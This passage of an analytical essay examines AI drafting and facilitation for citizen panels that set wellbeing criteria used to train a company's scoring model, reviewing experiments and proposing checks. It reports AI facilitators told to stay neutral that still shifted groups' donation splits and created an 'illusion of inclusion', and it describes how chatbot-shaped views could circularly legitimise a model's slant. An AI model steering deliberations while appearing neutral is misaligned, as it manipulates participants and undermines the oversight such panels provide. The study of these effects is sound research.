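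The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model makes no mistakes. In a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's predictions get worse. They also limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. With a limit of 200 words, a group of seven among 33 panelists would control about 42 words. Using GPT-4o, their method beat four simpler ones on opinions from an online deliberation and from drug reviews, both in how satisfied people were likely to be and in how proportionally it represented them.

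With five statements instead of one standard, a company can still test its model on any ranking that all five support, as with the weights in Sen's argument. If the statements lead to different rankings, the company knows that the panel hasn't settled the question, which a single compromise text could have hidden.

### How drafting can become circular

A list of statements preserves disagreements but doesn't remove an influence that all the members share. Imagine the following sequence:

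1. For three years, panelists have talked to chatbots that describe loneliness in terms of "connection" and "feeling heard". Some panelists now use these terms themselves.
2. On the panel, they discuss whether the evening talks count as company. A similar model drafts their conclusion: "Everyone needs regular connection in which they feel heard."
3. The wording sounds natural to them, and 30 of the 33 members approve it.
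4. The company turns the text into rating instructions. Raters notice that the chatbot listens patiently every evening and give the evening talker a high score. Engineers retrain the scoring model on these ratings.

The panelists may have meant connection with people, but the draft didn't say so, and nobody objected because everyone read it in their own way. The panel then appears to have given a democratic mandate for the scoring model to count a chatbot as company.

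The steps are all plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Writing assistants can influence what people write and think, though nobody appears to have tested this for ideas of a good life. People adopt a mediator's wording. In two-thirds of rounds with the Habermas Machine, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. This may just mean that the statement was well written or that they had learned something. Developers already train models on text that people have approved, as DeepMind did when it trained the Habermas Machine's drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. No published experiment appears to have followed the whole sequence.

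### Why approval cannot detect it

When members vote on a draft, they compare it with what they think at that moment. If chatbots have already changed their views, a draft with the same slant will match those views well. The vote can expose a slant only if members don't share it or if they notice it.

Suppose the company believes there is a 30% chance that its draft is slanted towards chatbots. If panels approve 90% of faithful drafts and 85% of slanted ones, approval only lowers that chance to about 29%. If panels approve both kinds equally often, the chance stays at 30%, however large the majority.

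Choosing drafts for their expected approval makes the vote even less informative. Suppose 16 drafts would win 70% approval on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would pick a draft with about 84%. The extra 14 points come from picking the most popular draft and aren't evidence that this draft is more faithful to the discussion than the others.

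Asking members whether they were happy with the process doesn't help much either. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that people in live discussions preferred having an AI facilitator even though it measurably steered them. Sætra worries that people will examine a machine's statements less critically because they consider it neutral. Participants in the DeepMind experiments did regard the AI's statements as less biased than those of human mediators.

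### Comparing drafts

One possible check is to have a person draft a statement from the same transcript without AI, then show members both drafts without saying who wrote which, because people may judge the same text differently if they believe a machine wrote it. The two drafts should also be about equally long.

With 33 members, a panel is too small for a vote between the human and AI drafts to reveal much. If 56% of people prefer the AI's draft, as in the DeepMind experiment, it takes about 540 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. It would be more useful to ask the members what each draft leaves out and what it would imply for the evening talker. If the human draft says "friends" where the AI's says "connection", the panel can discuss which one it meant. Human drafters have their own biases, so two drafters would be better than one.

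Organisers could also use drafting models from different companies, which can reveal one model's quirks but may miss more important biases that the models share. All 18 models in the 2025 audit represented self-identified minorities less well. On Habermolt, some users ran their agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. The opinions these agents wrote were about as similar to each other (0.747, where 1 means the same) as those written by the site's own agents (0.745). When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, similarity fell to 0.649, although there were only 33 such opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without asking their users began with the same phrase.

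Organisers learn much less when two models' drafts agree than when they differ in substance, which shows that at least one draft has added or lost something.

### Tracing sentences and voting first

A more direct check is to trace each sentence of the draft to the contributions behind it. A panel of 33 might produce a hundred or so written contributions, which two people could check by hand, removing any sentence that no contribution supports. This would catch invented opinions, which Tessler and colleagues identify in their 2026 essay as a risk when a model combines a thousand contributions.

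The organisers should also check in the other direction, from each contribution to the draft, because a draft can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the widower's story. Members could do this themselves by marking where the draft covers their main point, or writing "missing" if it doesn't. It would help to collect these answers privately, because someone who thinks her view is unusual may be reluctant to object in front of the group.

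Tracing doesn't show whether the draft gives each view the right weight. "Some members felt that a chatbot is not company" can be traced to what members said even if 26 of the 33 said it. The simplest protection is for members to vote on each criterion before drafting starts. They could propose the criteria in their own words, aloud or on paper. If they decide by 26 votes to 7 that only contact with people counts as company, a draft about "connection" plainly fails to report that decision.

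Members who vote first may miss compromises that only drafting would uncover. They should therefore be free to change a criterion after reading the draft, as long as they vote again and the record shows both results. The company could then see which parts of the standard existed before the model wrote anything. If most of the later changes favour chatbots, the company has a specific reason to suspect steering and can ask another group to vote on the same criteria without a draft.

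I expect early votes and two-way tracing to catch more errors than the other checks, and a panel can do both in an afternoon.

Neither check can show how chatbots affected members' views before the panel met. To find that out, the company still has to compare users with non-users.

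## Experiments with AI facilitators in live discussion

Panel members can read and reject an AI mediator's draft, but no single document records how an AI facilitator influenced them while they were still forming their views. Researchers can measure that influence only by comparing groups that had an AI facilitator with similar groups that didn't.

### Dividing $7,200 among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* describes two experiments at Google DeepMind in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately split it again. The more a group agreed, the more its final split counted towards the donations.

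The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), each given the same short instruction to help the group agree. People liked Claude least, although it left them the most room to talk.

In the second experiment, 675 people each had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. In one of the Gemini rounds, it mostly summarised the discussion. In the other, it watched for problems, such as a member who had gone quiet or a group that agreed without giving reasons, and stepped in when it found one.

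| Second experiment, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Watching for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Words written by the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

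Neither style significantly changed how much groups agreed. There was little room for improvement, since members finished in complete agreement in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator. Members of a panel deciding whether a chatbot counts as company would probably disagree more at the start, and they would have days instead of minutes to discuss it.

When asked afterwards which round they had preferred, members chose the facilitated ones significantly more often, and many said the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. But members didn't contribute more equally with a facilitator, and the summarising facilitator wrote more than the three members combined. Nor did members report feeling more heard when they rated each round straight after it ended. The researchers call this mismatch an illusion of inclusion. Organisers therefore can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find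 out whether a facilitator helped quieter members.

### How a neutral facilitator can move the result

The facilitators also changed where the money went, although both had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own. Compared with rounds without a facilitator, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising style and 5.5 points lower with the other. The average share in a round was a third, so the larger drop was about a sixth of the average share.

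After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the facilitator's summaries may have caused the shifts by drawing attention to unusual proposals. If three members propose giving a charity 35%, 30% and 5%, for example, they might pass over the 5% on their own. But if the facilitator says that proposals range from 5% to 35%, the lowest figure gets as much attention as the highest. It can then act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people disagreed more, which fits this explanation because there were more unusual proposals to repeat.

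The researchers didn't test this explanation, for instance by telling a facilitator never to repeat a number. It also fits one result poorly, because the facilitator designed to summarise moved this charity's share less (3.8) than the one designed to watch for problems (5.5). That difference may be chance, but repetition may also explain only part of the shift.

The search for steering was exploratory too. With nine charities and two styles, there were 18 chances to find a shift by luck. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women were significant at the 0.001 level, and 18 tests at that level would produce a false positive less than 2% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain them. But the largest of many estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the true shift may be smaller than 5.5 points.

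Even a shift of this size could change a panel's verdict. In the earlier example, where one user has more company and the other has more peace of mind, the order flips when company gets a weight of about 0.43. A panel that would have chosen 0.45 on its own but chooses 0.395 with a facilitator reverses its judgement of who is better off, and this could happen even if its members were unanimous and pleased with the discussion.

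Asking members to write down their own weights first wouldn't prevent this, since people in the charity experiment did so and still shifted. The facilitator could reduce anchoring by showing all 33 weights at once instead of naming the highest and lowest.

### A task with a correct answer

AI facilitation had a much clearer benefit in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 138 groups of three tried to pick the best of three job candidates, defined as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member saw only some of the ratings, and each member's ratings favoured a different candidate. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling their ratings. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile.

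The facilitator, GPT-5, wasn't given the ratings or the answer. As messages came in, it gave a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a challenge to an early consensus each a score from 0 to 100 for how much it would benefit the discussion. If the highest score was above 70, the facilitator wrote that type of message. In some groups one facilitator addressed everyone, and in others each member had a private one.

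Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. With either kind of AI facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of the private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 pieces compared with 1.7.

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitated groups were more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups in which two members had found the right answer and the third was persuaded to agree. That is an improvement when the answer is right, but on a question without a correct answer, the same push towards unanimity might only hide a disagreement.

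An earlier experiment used a harder hidden profile, in which every member's information favoured the same wrong option. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the unfacilitated groups.

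But only 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI-facilitated groups had chosen by counting the good and bad points their members mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city. Many of them therefore had the facts they needed but didn't use them, probably because everyone had arrived preferring the same city. The facilitator in the hiring experiment ran on a newer model and challenged early agreement, so it isn't clear whether that experiment succeeded because of the better facilitator or the easier task.

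### Which task is more like the panel's?

The hiring and charity results are compatible because a facilitator can help in different ways in the two tasks. In the hiring task, the candidates' ratings determined the right choice once members shared them, so getting members to talk and compare information led to better decisions. In the charity task, everyone had the same information and no split was correct. A facilitator that summarised and asked questions could still change how members weighed the charities, but there was no way to tell whether the new weights were better.

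Choosing wellbeing criteria, like dividing money among charities, has no correct answer. If a panel with an AI facilitator gives friendship less weight against peace of mind than a panel without one does, the company can't check which panel was right. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help with such decisions.

Panel members do have private information about their own lives. One member may know what it was like to give up talking to a chatbot every evening, and a facilitator that gets her to speak could improve the discussion, much as one did in the hiring task. Indicators also depend partly on facts, and members can pool what they know.

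A company could therefore reasonably use an AI facilitator when the panel discusses indicators and leave criteria and thresholds to human facilitators. The groups that chose the wrong city are still a reason for caution. If chatbots have moved all the members' views in the same direction, a facilitator may bring out the facts against those views without changing anyone's mind.

### Speaking up for someone who is outnumbered

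AI facilitators might also help members who are afraid to disagree. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in South Korea with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, and told the junior that the seniors would decide on a bonus.

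Every group made two decisions by text chat, one without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted its own arguments against the majority. In the other half, the junior member could also send private messages to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, since nobody could tell whether an objection came from the AI or from a person.

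| Juniors' ratings (out of 7) | No AI | AI's own arguments | AI also passing on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfied with the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors who could send private messages wrote somewhat more in the group chat but felt less safe and less satisfied. Juniors in groups where the AI gave only its own arguments were more satisfied than those without AI, and one said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Neither version gave juniors much power over the result, as about 80% of all decisions went the way the seniors wanted.

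The interviews help explain why passing on messages backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Another said the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. The seniors didn't know that the junior could speak through the AI, so they understandably ignored objections that seemed to come from a program with nothing at stake. But the junior saw their own argument ignored and couldn't defend it without revealing who had written it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a position paper on the same experiment, argues that hiding who said something doesn't ensure that people listen to it.

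Only 12 juniors tried each version, and they were playing a role, so the exact ratings may not apply to other groups. The seniors' reason for ignoring the AI probably does apply, and it would be stronger on a panel about chatbots. If a member who talks to a chatbot in the evenings is too embarrassed to defend her habit and an AI facilitator defends it for her, the other members would be reading a chatbot's argument that chatbots are good company.

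A human facilitator could instead read out her note and say only that a member wrote it. The others would find it hard to guess who in a group of 33, unlike in a group with only one junior member. Recordings are another option. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Collective Decisions* that people who explored others' recorded experiences saw decisions that went against them as more legitimate.

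Korean seniors ignored an AI while charity groups were influenced by one, possibly because the AI in Korea argued against the group, whereas the charity facilitators mostly repeated what members had said. People may dismiss an AI's opinion and still accept its summary of their colleagues' opinions. If so, telling panelists to disregard the AI's views would do little to protect them from being steered. Nobody appears to have tested this.

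### Human facilitators also sway groups

Human facilitators, the usual alternative to AI ones on a citizen panel, may also influence the result. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, measured this influence in a politics course at Yale, where 107 students who didn't know they were in an experiment discussed their coursework in small groups and then held a binding vote. Graduate students moderated, and in randomly chosen groups they read out three short statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

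In groups with a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for one long paper over several short ones. Moderators who favoured the long paper raised that share by about 20 percentage points. In a second vote, on exams, moderators who favoured the unpopular option had a similar effect, even though they complained that the script left them feeling paralysed.

Professional facilitators are supposed to keep their opinions to themselves, and this seems to limit their influence on participants. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment in which moderators voiced no view, and whether they were active or passive made no robust difference to what participants thought. They also cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which who moderated a group accounted for more than a third of the variation in results. The moderators were public officials and civic leaders, and opinions moved towards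 the moderators' preferences.

These effects can't be compared in size with the 5.5 points in the charity experiment, because a share of votes and a share of a budget are different measures. The Yale moderators were also trying to persuade, while the AI was instructed not to.

The more important difference for a reference panel is that human facilitators don't all lean the same way. A panel of 33 might sit at six tables, each with its own facilitator. If each facilitator shifted their table's result by about 10 points in a random direction, the panel's average would typically be off by only 10/√6, or about 4 points. An AI that shifted every table by 5.5 points in the same direction would shift the average by 5.5 points. A second panel with different human facilitators would probably err differently, which the company might notice, whereas a second panel with the same AI would repeat the error.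 Human facilitators can also share a bias, particularly if they all come from one firm, but organisers can choose them from several.

Alsobay and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of human and AI facilitators by giving some groups an untrained human facilitator with the same basic instructions as the AI. These groups chose the best city 30% of the time, compared with 23% for groups with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI got people to share more facts. It addressed members by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. A trained facilitator might have done better than either, but no published experiment appears to have compared one with an AI on a question of values.

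Cost is the main argument for AI facilitators. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. Hiring six of them for four days would cost $36,000 to $72,000. A company whose model scores millions of conversations could afford that more easily than a small town.

### Who would accept the invitation?

An AI facilitator could influence a panel before it meets by putting some people off joining. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in running a citizens' discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person read six descriptions, three of tasks done by AI and three of tasks done by people, and said how interested they would be in joining.

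Interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) when AI did the task. People also expected a discussion run with AI to be lower quality. They particularly disliked the idea of AI summarising and organising arguments, which researchers often consider its most promising use, but they didn't mind AI checking facts.

The average drop in interest was small, but it was larger for people who worried more about the risks of AI. Interest fell by about 0.43 points among people one point more worried than average, and by 0.17 among people one point less worried. People who saw large benefits in AI were about as willing to join either kind of discussion.

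The survey measured interest, and many people who express interest in a panel never turn up. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) contrasts the survey with the favourable reactions to the Habermas Machine and points out that the survey's respondents hadn't seen an AI facilitator at work. They might have changed their minds after trying one. But people invited to a panel also have to decide from a description, whereas the favourable reactions came from people who had already agreed to take part.

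A modest difference in willingness can noticeably change who takes part, because so few people accept such invitations. In the following example, half of the public are sceptical of AI. Among sceptics, 35% count the evening talks as company, compared with 65% of everyone else, so the public is evenly split overall.

| Sceptics who accept | Others who accept | Sceptics on a panel of 33 | Chance that most members start out counting the talks as company |
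|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 16 or 17 | 50% |
| 3% | 4% | 14 | 60% |
| 2% | 4% | 11 | 72% |

The figures are invented, and we can't tell from the German survey which row is realistic. But the bias would always be towards people who are comfortable with AI, and balancing the panel by age, gender and education might not correct it. Sceptics and non-users aren't the same group, and in the survey, experience with AI mattered less than beliefs about its risks. Still, both groups are likely to include many of the members who would challenge a favourable view of chatbots.

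Organisers could ask people about their attitude to AI when they respond to the invitation and balance the panel on the answers. This would restore the number of sceptics, but the panel might still lack those most opposed to AI, who may already have thrown the letter away. Leaving AI out of the letter would mislead the people who would have refused because of it. Organisers could also offer a table with a human facilitator to anyone who asks for one, but sceptics and enthusiasts would then end up in separate conversations. It would be simpler to have human facilitators at every table and to say so in the invitation.
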